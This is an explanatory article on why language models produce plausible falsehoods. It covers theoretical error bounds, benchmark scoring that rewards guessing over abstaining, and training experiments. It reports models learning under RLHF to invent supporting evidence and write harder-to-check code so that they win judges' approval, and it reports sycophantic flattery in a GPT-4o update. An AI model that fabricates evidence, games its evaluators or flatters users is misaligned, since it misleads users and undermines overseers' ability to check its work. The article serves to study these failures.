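# Plausible but incorrect AI claims and the incentives to promote them unchecked

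## What a plausible but incorrect claim is

A plausible falsehood is a false statement that a non-expert would accept on a casual reading. People have always produced them, and large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now do too, in the same fluent prose as their many true statements. When a model presents a plausible falsehood as fact, researchers usually call it a hallucination. Readers often cannot tell these statements from sound ones, and people who publish AI output or advertise AI systems can gain from material that looks right before anyone has checked it.

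Illingworth (2026) gives an example in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*. In April 2026 he asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to summarise a research paper he had written with Kirsten Jack. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth and Jack had not studied memory, and the 27% figure does not appear in the paper. They had run poetry workshops with a group in Manchester that supports people with mental health needs and a group in Bristol that works with asylum seekers and refugees, then analysed the participants' poems to learn what they knew and thought about environmental change. The summary also gave the wrong year.

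The paper settles whether the claim was true, but that is separate from whether it looked true. Illingworth writes that a figure such as 27% is "the kind of detail that makes a sentence ...". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a similar case in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation in computer science. One answer was "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", at Harvard in 2005; another was "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", at MIT in 2007. Someone in Kalai's field might well have chosen either title, but all three chatbots' answers were wrong.

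A claim is a confident assertion if its wording shows no sign of doubt, whether or not it is likely to be right. The invented finding had the assured tone of an abstract, but a correct summary would have had the same tone, so the tone couldn't be used to tell them apart. How sure a reader becomes depends on what that reader already knows. Illingworth knew at once that the claim was false because the paper was his own, but he writes that he couldn't have known from the summary alone if the paper had been somebody else's.

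Calibration is the match between how sure a model or person is and how often they are right. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 80% confidence to a hundred answers, about eighty are correct. Papers differ on how well calibrated models are. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which proposes a way for users to rate a chatbot's reliability, cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes models as systematically overestimating their chance of being right. The question format may explain part of the difference. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probability the model gives to each option, while a chatbot user sees only a sentence.

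A model can also abstain, or decline to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew it. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. Abstaining would have served the user better than any of these answers. However, a model that always abstained would be useless, even though it would make no errors.

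### How developers make a language model

Developers build a model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text split into tokens (words or parts of words). At each point it assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. To write, the model repeats this prediction, adding one token at a time. It picks randomly among the most likely tokens instead of always taking the most probable one. *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) explains that this randomness better imitates the variety of human writing.

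OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the plain-language companion to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, starts its explanation from the fact that nobody labels the training text true or false. The model learns only from examples of fluent language. Large models rarely make mistakes in spelling or closing brackets because these follow regular patterns, whereas a stranger's birthday follows none. The mathematical argument that pretraining will leave some errors is based on this difference.

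The second stage adjusts the model for use, largely through training on human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Pantsar and Fabry list three aims for this stage: correct and coherent language, accurate statements and harmless content. Raters can judge coherence at a glance, but to judge accuracy they have to know the subject or look it up.

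The model therefore learns the raters' preferences from their ratings. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes annotators who often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and a reward model that learns this preference. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* adds that raters prefer answers that agree with them. However, Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training on human feedback has reduced some hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. An ordinary rater has a fair chance of recognising those falsehoods, but not an invented dissertation title.

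Many chatbots also use retrieval, which means they search documents, often on the web, and base their answers on what they find, usually with citations. Retrieval can supply facts that the model would otherwise get wrong, but the answers can also repeat falsehoods from the documents. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, recounts that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview, a feature of its search results, cited as fact an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers. Some researchers define hallucination as output with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. The bee claim is a doubtful case under that definition because it had a source, but the distinction makes little difference to someone reading the search results.

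### Why checking costs more than writing

A language model needs no more computation to write a false sentence than a true one of the same length, and a reader takes in either within seconds. Checking the sentence takes longer because the reader has to find something to compare it with. Illingworth estimates about two minutes to open a source and check a figure, and maybe ten to read around it. These are one academic's estimates, and a reader new to the field would probably need longer. At two minutes a statement, a page with fifteen checkable statements takes half an hour to check, compared with two or three minutes to read.

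The estimate also assumes that there is a source to open. Illingworth advises users to ask the chatbot for the title, author, year and link behind every number, with the exact sentence that supports it, but he warns that a chatbot can invent both the source and the sentence. An invented reference is fairly easy to expose, since a search turns up nothing, and such references have almost stopped appearing in his own use. He now sees overclaims instead, where the source is real but the summary goes beyond it, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause or by turning a limitation that the researchers raised about their own work into a key finding. A reader who follows the link finds a genuine paper on the right subject and may stop there, but catching the error requires reading and understanding the paper. As models improve, the remaining errors can take more work to find, and readers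 have less reason to look for them.

Some claims are easy to check. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials the answer was always 2 or 3. The correct answer is 1, which a reader can confirm by counting the letters in the question. A false dissertation title is harder to check because the reader has to find the library record. Publishers and platforms have the same problem with a large number of claims. Shao names budget and volume among the reasons filters struggle to stop subtle errors after a model has produced them.

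An expert seems to check a claim without effort because they did the work earlier. Even a little knowledge would have helped with the poetry paper. In *Rhyme and reason*, Illingworth and Jack (2018) analysed the poems using an interpretive phenomenological approach, a close study of how people experience their own lives. Someone who knew this would have wondered how such a study could produce a percentage gain in memory. A layperson can judge the claim only by its grammar, tone and precise number.

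The surface of a claim used to be a better guide to whether it was correct. Early language models often produced nonsense, as the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) points out, so their errors were easier to spot. Better training has removed obvious mistakes faster than mistakes that take knowledge to recognize. Pantsar and Fabry quote other philosophers' view that a hallucination is "impossible to detect if one isn't already knowledgeable on the topic". That is too strong for readers who are willing to look things up, but close to right for those who have only the answer. Experiments are needed to show how much people rely on fluency and tone.

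### The dispute over the name

Kalai and colleagues use the word "hallucination" but concede that AI hallucinations differ fundamentally from the human experience. The philosophers Pantsar and Fabry think this concession should go further. A human hallucination is a perceptual experience of something that isn't there. There is no evidence that chatbots have perceptual experiences, and their mistakes arise in producing language, which is closer to acting than to perceiving. Psychologists and philosophers also disagree about what hallucinations are, so the comparison explains a new phenomenon by an unclear one. Pantsar and Fabry also suspect a commercial motive, since "hallucination" may hide a product's weakness better than "mistake" does. Their only evidence for this is that companies habitually use the word.

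KMWorld's *On Chat AI and BS* defends the word "hallucination". It argues that everything a language model produces is a hallucination and that most of it happens to be true, just as a delirious traveller might imagine an oasis where there really is one.

Others prefer "confabulation", the term for people filling a gap in memory with an invented story without meaning to deceive. Pantsar and Fabry reply that a chatbot has no personal past to misremember. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) has since used the word more narrowly, for wrong answers that persist whatever one changes when asking, for instance because the training data lacked the fact. It uses "semantic illusion" for wrong answers the model gives despite having the relevant information. This distinction is useful to anyone trying to fix the error, even if the psychology may be doubtful, because rewording the question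 can help only with a semantic illusion.

The third candidate is "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for what people say without caring whether it is true. He distinguished it from lying, since a liar cares about the truth, if only to hide it. In a 2024 article, *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater of the University of Glasgow applied the term to chatbots. They call bullshit "hard" if the speaker intends to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, and "soft" if not. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, because its makers designed it to write convincing text and it cannot care whether the text is true. They worry that the word "hallucination" suggests a fault of perception, which better inputs would cure.

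Pantsar and Fabry object that even soft bullshit presupposes a speaker with an agenda, and a chatbot has none. Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, argues that Frankfurt's concept requires a motive that threatens truth, since an actor rehearsing a script is also indifferent to truth but isn't bullshitting. He adds that a model can track truth indirectly, much as a compass helps a walker find north by tracking the Earth's magnetic field. For example, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is "Juliet", which also makes the sentence true.

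Gunkel and Coghlan object that the label "bullshit" covers too much. In *Output first*, an undated talk that takes up their objection, Wyatt contrasts a chatbot's list of five nonexistent articles with a chatbot's report that finds real flaws in a draft. Both are bullshit on the Glasgow account. Wyatt would judge the output rather than the speaker's state of mind, and call an assertion bullshit if it is offered as a contribution to an inquiry but furthers none of that inquiry's aims.

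Much of the disagreement over terminology is about whether the name should describe how a claim is produced or the claim itself. Hicks and his co-authors are right that pretraining has no separate test for truth. But training on human feedback does reward accuracy where raters can see it, so "indifferent" is too strong for a finished chatbot. Pantsar and Fabry would drop the metaphors and write "factually incorrect" or "wrong". Those terms are hard to dispute, but they cover both the misspelling that everyone notices and the 27% that almost nobody would. "Plausible falsehood" distinguishes the two without implying anything about minds. Most researchers still publish their measurements under the word "hallucination", which does little harm as a name for the output alone.

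### Hype

People can mislead others about AI even when no model has produced a false statement. Hype is publicity that claims more for a system or result than the evidence available at the time supports. Some hype later proves correct, but readers at the time had no better grounds for believing it than for believing the claims that failed. The publisher also has an advantage, because a company can write an announcement in an afternoon, while outsiders may need weeks, and access to the system, to test it.

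Evidence on where plausible falsehoods come from and why people believe them includes mathematical analysis, training experiments and experiments on readers. Evidence on how often confident claims are wrong and whether anyone catches the errors includes measurements of deployed systems, records of product launches, tests of advertised accuracy and trials of checking methods.

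## The mathematical case that training and scoring reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination in two steps. They prove that a base model, meaning one that has been through pretraining only, makes some errors even if every sentence in its training text is true. They then argue that the errors persist through later training because developers compare models on tests where a guess scores better than "I don't know". This second step combines simple arithmetic with a survey of tests, but it also depends on how developers respond to test scores, which can't be settled mathematically.

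### From judging statements to writing them

Pretraining aims to match the whole distribution of text, that is, how probable each possible document is. The theorem is about models that get reasonably close to this goal. It can't show that every trained model will make errors, because some make none. For example, a model could always abstain or only repeat sentences from an error-free text, but it would be a poor model of language.

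Kalai and colleagues compare writing with the easier task of judging whether a string is valid. They split a set of plausible strings (statements or documents) into valid strings, V, and errors, E. In their Is-It-Valid problem, a classifier labels strings as valid or as errors. Half of the strings come from the training text, which the theorem assumes to be free of errors, and the other half are picked at random from E. Random guessing would get half of the labels wrong.

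Any language model can act as this classifier, because it gives every string a probability. The rule is to label a string valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem then turns the model's failure rate at judging into a minimum failure rate at writing:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that a string the model generates is an error, and err_iiv is the share of strings it mislabels in the Is-It-Valid problem. The fraction |V|/|E| is the number of valid strings divided by the number of errors, which is tiny when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. For the strings to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, δ is the difference between how often the model generates them and how often they occur in the training text.

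In the proof, a mislabelled string is either an error above the threshold or a valid string below it. Each error above the threshold adds more than 1/|E| to the probability that the model generates an error. If valid strings below the threshold make up much of the training text, the model must generate strings from below the threshold about as often, to within δ. The valid strings among these have a total probability of at most |V|/|E| under the model, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest are errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid strings and errors each make up half of the judging problem.

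The bound can be close to the actual error rate, as an example with birthdays shows. Suppose a model has to give the birthdays of people its training text never mentioned, and that text of this kind always names a date. For each person there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The model can't tell the right date from the wrong ones, so err_iiv is about one half. The bound then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or about 99.5%, minus δ. Picking dates at random would give an error rate of 99.7%, only slightly above the bound when δ is small.

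The argument applies whether or not a model predicts the next word, and whatever its network design. It also covers errors that missing facts do not cause. A trigram model, a common type in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the two before it. If a sentence begins "She lost it and was completely out of", the model bases its next word only on "out of", which fits both "her mind" and "his mind". Kalai and colleagues prove that it must be wrong at least half the time when sentences about "she" and "he" are equally common. A model that used more of the sentence would help, but more training text would not. They similarly attribute DeepSeek-V3's miscounting of the Ds in DEEPSEEK to the fact that models process tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

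### Facts that appear once

The theory also predicts a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proved the original version of this result, and the 2025 paper extends it to questions and abstentions.

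The reasoning comes from a statistical estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. If a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies and 50 of them belong to species caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 5%. In the same way, the share of training examples whose fact appears only once estimates how much is missing from the training text. The text contains no clue to the missing facts, so Kalai and colleagues can assume in their proof that somebody picks the right answers at random after training, without changing what the model could have learned.

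The full bound subtracts several terms from the single-appearance rate, sr:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The bound holds with a probability of at least 99%. With a billion examples and a single-appearance rate of 20%, it gives a minimum error rate of about 19%, minus δ. With a million examples it gives only about 8%, and with ten thousand it falls below zero and is uninformative. The bound is therefore close to 20% only for very large training sets and well-calibrated models. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated procedure whose error rate is no higher than the single-appearance rate, apart from a small sampling term. It memorises the answers it has seen and, for other questions, either declines to answer or picks an answer at random.

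Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction on bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each model trained on 10,000 statements and generated 10,000 more. The training statements were film records from IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. By repeating some records more than others, they varied the share that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

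That is half of what the single-appearance rate alone would suggest. A single-appearance rate of 20% went with a hallucination rate of only about 10%. This is consistent with the theorem, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration rose too. Miao and Kearns then deliberately made models less calibrated by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, so that more probability went to well-learned facts. This cut hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations. In fine-tuned language models, lower single-appearance rates again went with less hallucination. The published paper lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, initials and employers that match Kalai and Vempala, so a replication by people further from the theory would be useful.

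### What the bound assumes about calibration

The bound predicts errors only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect this after pretraining. Pretraining adjusts the model to reduce its loss, which is high when the model gives real text a low probability. Suppose someone multiplied the probabilities of all the strings above the threshold by the same factor, then rescaled all probabilities to add up to 1. The rate at which this would change the loss equals δ. If δ isn't zero, a small adjustment of this kind would lower the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum. This assumes that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

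A small δ is a modest requirement, since a model that gave every string the same probability would have a δ of zero without having learned anything about language. OpenAI also tested GPT-4's calibration in the usual sense, using multiple-choice questions, and found that it was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after the second stage.

The theorem therefore does not show that finished chatbots must hallucinate. Later training can make δ large, and the bound may then fall to zero. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, which never hallucinates because it answers what it can and otherwise outputs "I don't know". In their plain-language summary, they distinguish this from perfect accuracy, which no model can reach because some questions have no available answer. A model that has to answer those questions will get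 some wrong, but it can avoid these errors if it is allowed to abstain.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that within the 2024 framework, giving up calibration is not enough to avoid hallucination. If a model's "innovation", the probability it gives to statements absent from its training data, is above zero, the model hallucinates with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. The database program avoids hallucination because it produces nothing new. One of Kalai and Vempala's original bounds weakened as the training set grew, which left open the possibility that enough data would remove the problem. The new bounds do not weaken in this way, so more data alone cannot eliminate hallucination in a model that innovates.

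However, these results assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but wrong for arithmetic, since a model that has learned to add can give a correct sum it never saw in training. The framework also defines a fact as any statement that can occur in the source of the training text, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks.

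In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) show that the 2024 assumptions leave almost no room for discovery. Yet models do make discoveries. For example, leading models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data makes plausible but does not settle. If each statement on the frontier has a 50% chance of being true, a model that draws on it should produce one hallucination there for every discovery, or nine if the chance is 10%.

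They also trained models from two families to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences that would produce a given pattern of gene regulation. The models had to recover answers published after their training data ended. Models trained on more facts that appeared only once made more discoveries, but the effect weakened when repeated training made them less calibrated. The repetition that Miao and Kearns recommend for reducing hallucination might therefore also reduce discoveries in research, although neither group measured that trade-off directly.

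### Breadth against accuracy

Another line of theory reaches a similar conclusion without using calibration. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan described a game in which an adversary chooses a "language" (any set of valid strings) and reveals its members one at a time. A generator sees only these valid examples and gets no feedback on its errors. They proved that it can still learn to produce new strings that are all valid. But, as *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) notes, their algorithm suffers from mode collapse, meaning it ends up producing only a narrow range of the valid strings.

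A generator can easily achieve either accuracy or breadth alone. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) describes a generator that memorises its examples, which makes no errors but produces nothing new. It also describes one that can output every possible string, which covers all the valid strings but has no guarantee against errors. Later researchers proved that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid strings or fail to cover the valid ones. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* finds that when the generator must also cover the language promptly, it can minimise hallucination but not eliminate it.

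The amount of error depends on what the generator has to learn. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that there is a strict hierarchy, in which algorithms allowed a higher rate of hallucination can generate from more collections of languages. For one especially hard collection, an adversary can arrange the examples so that a given algorithm never produces a correct string. These are worst-case results against an adversary, so they don't predict how often a particular chatbot will be wrong. But they support the view that a model can improve its accuracy by covering less, and abstaining is the most direct way to do that.

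### Why guessing wins under binary grading

A model can avoid errors by abstaining, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way the field scores its tests gives developers a reason not to train models to abstain more. Under binary grading, a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing, so abstaining never has a higher expected score than guessing, however unsure the model is. A model that is 30% sure of an answer expects 0.3 points from giving it and 0 from abstaining. Even a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365.

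Counting only correct answers can rank a model that makes more errors above one that makes fewer. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 out of 100 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One abstains when unsure and scores 70 with no errors, while the other always guesses and scores 76 on average, with 24 errors.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, and found that nine used binary grading. These included the multiple-choice exams GPQA and MMLU-Pro, and SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's software fix passes the project's tests. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a scale from 1 to 10. A reply that doesn't help the user meaningfully is supposed to get 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations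 gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a hallucination even on WildBench. Several of the ten benchmarks use language models to grade answers, and these graders sometimes accept long wrong answers as correct, which further rewards bluffing.

The survey shows what the tests rewarded in 2025, but not how much they shaped the models. Companies have a motive to do well on the tests, and both Google and OpenAI have published results on several of the ten. But if raters prefer confident answers, training on human feedback could produce confident guessing by itself. The theory cannot separate the two causes, because it shows only which behaviour would earn the highest score. Separating them requires experiments that change only the reward.

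If a chatbot is still unsure after searching the web or reasoning through a question, a guess still has a better expected score than an abstention. Search and reasoning do leave it with fewer questions to guess at, because it can sometimes find the right document or work through a calculation. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which retrieval reduced hallucination. But retrieval may not help with a miscalculation, and neither retrieval nor reasoning can supply an answer that isn't available anywhere.

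### A stated penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring of existing benchmarks. Each question would come with a confidence threshold, t, and an instruction to answer only if the chance of being right is above t. A right answer would earn 1 point, an abstention would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1−t) points.

Abstaining always scores 0. If a model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is p − (1−p)·t/(1−t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than the threshold t. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points (the September 2025 text of the paper mistakenly gives 2). A model that is 30% sure would then have an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7×3 = −1.8 for guessing, so it should abstain. The table gives the expected score for answering at four thresholds, for models whose confidence is accurate.

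| Threshold t | Penalty | 30% sure | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (binary grading) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6 | −3 | −1 | 0.5 |

India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE have similarly deducted marks for wrong answers or given partial credit for blanks. Researchers had also put penalties into specialised hallucination tests before 2025. Kalai and colleagues think adding more such tests achieves little while the main leaderboards still reward guessing, so they want the penalties in the main benchmarks.

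They also want the instructions to state the threshold. If the penalty is hidden, the choice of penalty decides which model wins, because harsher penalties favour models that abstain more often. If the threshold is explicit, a single model can do best at every threshold by answering when its confidence is above it and otherwise abstaining. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. Testers can check it by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the rates of right and wrong answers, without asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

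The penalty works only if the model's confidence is accurate. A model that is 90% sure of answers that are right 30% of the time will keep answering at a threshold of 0.75 and lose an average of 1.8 points per answer. Developers can see the overconfidence in the score, but they still have to find a way to train it out. Early evidence suggests they can. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for abstaining reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

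Scoring each answer as right, wrong or "I don't know" is also crude, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Under their definition, a long biography with one wrong date is an error, just like one that is false throughout. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) instead proposes graded notions of hallucination, which would score a text on several scales. Graded scores would suit long answers better but would be harder to turn into a rule as simple as a fixed penalty. A model can also express doubt in ways that fall between answering and abstaining. For example, "sometime in autumn" would have been a true and fairly useful answer to the question about Kalai's birthday.

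In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield accepts that confidence thresholds would reduce hallucination, but thinks they would damage the user's experience. The article as published by Stuff adds that a model needs more computation to estimate its confidence than to guess, and that this will remain true even as computing gets cheaper. Xing concludes that the business incentives in consumer AI work against reducing hallucination.

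The objection is a stronger argument against relying on better scoring alone than against better scoring itself. Even if a benchmark uses several thresholds, a company doesn't have to sell a chatbot that abstains whenever it is less than 75% sure. It could set a low threshold for film recommendations and a high one for drug doses. But a new scoring rule would not change what customers prefer. If they choose the chatbot that always answers, its maker has a reason to keep the threshold low, regardless of how leaderboards are scored.

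## Training experiments that change what a model is rewarded for

Researchers can test how rewards affect truthfulness by training the same model on different rewards and checking its answers against the truth. The best-known experiment found that training on human approval made wrong answers more convincing without making more answers right. Critics later found serious faults in its setup, and accuracy rose sharply when they corrected one part of it. This suggests that the effect of training depends on whether the judge giving the reward can check the answer.

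### Rewarding approval instead of correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small models on tasks with known answers. Llama-2-7B answered questions about long passages from the QuALITY reading test. For each question, it chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argued for its choice. Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote programs for problems from the APPS collection, which has an average of 34 tests per problem that a correct program must pass.

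For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues used two reward models. The task-specific one learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments. The general one learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and pick the better one. The researchers had too few human verdicts on code to train a reward model, so they imitated the way people check programs. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward's correlation with human verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63).

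People then judged answers to 250 sampled questions per task, without knowing whether each answer came from the model before or after training. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes for each reading question, with the passage on screen. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups, but approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. The false approval rate, which Wen and colleagues calculated from questions the model got wrong both before and after training, rose by 18 to 24 points.

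| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | False approval rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Code, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, the judges did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540), so they hadn't become careless.

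The reading model invented evidence both before and after training. The untrained version's inventions were sometimes nonsense or supported the other answer, while the trained version's fitted its argument. In an answer about open-access journals, the trained model made up economic statistics, and a judge wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained model also stopped switching sides halfway through an argument and made subtler errors about cause and effect. Training made the programs harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so judges relied on running tests. One wrong program from the trained model passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its judge found the error easily because the code was clearly laid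 out.

In a control run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models only for being correct, and people judged a subset of 160 questions. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false approval rate rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. On the reading task, the reward did not encourage good explanations, so they were often unconvincing and many judges chose "unsure". On the programming task, judges became more confident and better calibrated. So the training procedure could improve accuracy, at least when the reward depended on it.

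Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. A similar method had caught a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code almost perfectly, but their method did little better than chance on the model trained for approval.

### Whether the judge could check

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll were rerunning this experiment to extend it when they noticed that the trained reading model gave the same letter, always A or always B, for about 98% of questions. They explain why in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The code cut each story off after 482 tokens, although the stories average about 5,000. When they asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories contained enough information to answer the question, it said no for 86–88% of them. The reward models'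 input did not include the story.

The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could still judge how plausible an argument sounded but not whether the answer was correct. Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the newer Llama 3.1, gave both the model and the reward model the full story, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in their rerun of the original setup it fell slightly while the reward rose.

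The researchers then kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full text accounts for most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which means the original decline also depended on the older model or its prompts.

In their reanalysis, Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often people would wrongly approve the corrected model's remaining errors. They found a milder version of the same fault in the programming task but did not retrain the programming model. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a 384-token limit on the model's output may have encouraged dense code independently of any incentive to persuade.

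Wen and his co-authors replied that the limits were deliberate, because real evaluators also work with incomplete information. That is reasonable to study, but the paper presented its setup as standard practice and did not mention that the stories were shortened. A developer who wanted accurate answers would not normally hide the text from both the model and the judge. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how much ordinary training on human feedback misleads people.

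The experiment by Wen and colleagues is better evidence about training with a judge who can't check the answers. The human evaluators did have the whole passage, and they still approved more of the wrong answers after the model was trained. Judges who can't check answers are also common outside the laboratory. Wen and colleagues note that much of the feedback companies use comes from anonymous users who may spend about a minute on an evaluation.

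### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with a user's views even when they are wrong. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for users' feedback has already led to misleading behaviour in deployed systems. The clearest case is from April 2025, when OpenAI added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI believes the update weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. However, the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the effect of the buttons cannot be separated from the effects of those changes.

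Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had measured the problem earlier in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, which tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, and Llama 2's fell the most.

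Sharma and colleagues tested whether human ratings were responsible for sycophancy by labelling 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's training data for 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But the ratings also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. The researchers then used the reward model behind Claude 2 to select answers and to train a model. Some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. The same reward model selected more truthful answers when they first showed it a conversation in which the user asked for the truth.

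Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this kind of training makes sycophancy worse. In the standard idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is its reward and β is the strength of training, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the user's message contains a false belief and the model agrees with it a fraction p of the time. The change in that fraction is

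change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z

Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over agreeing answers, m₀ is the average over correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. Sycophancy rises exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. For example, if a model agrees 20% of the time and agreeing answers have twice the average weight of correcting ones, it will agree 33% of the time after training. If it starts at 1%, the same reward raises this to about 2%. It is therefore hard to train a model to abandon a fact it is already sure of.

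The formula averages an exponential of the reward, so a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh many with low rewards. Strong training may then increase sycophancy even though the reward model scores corrections higher on average.

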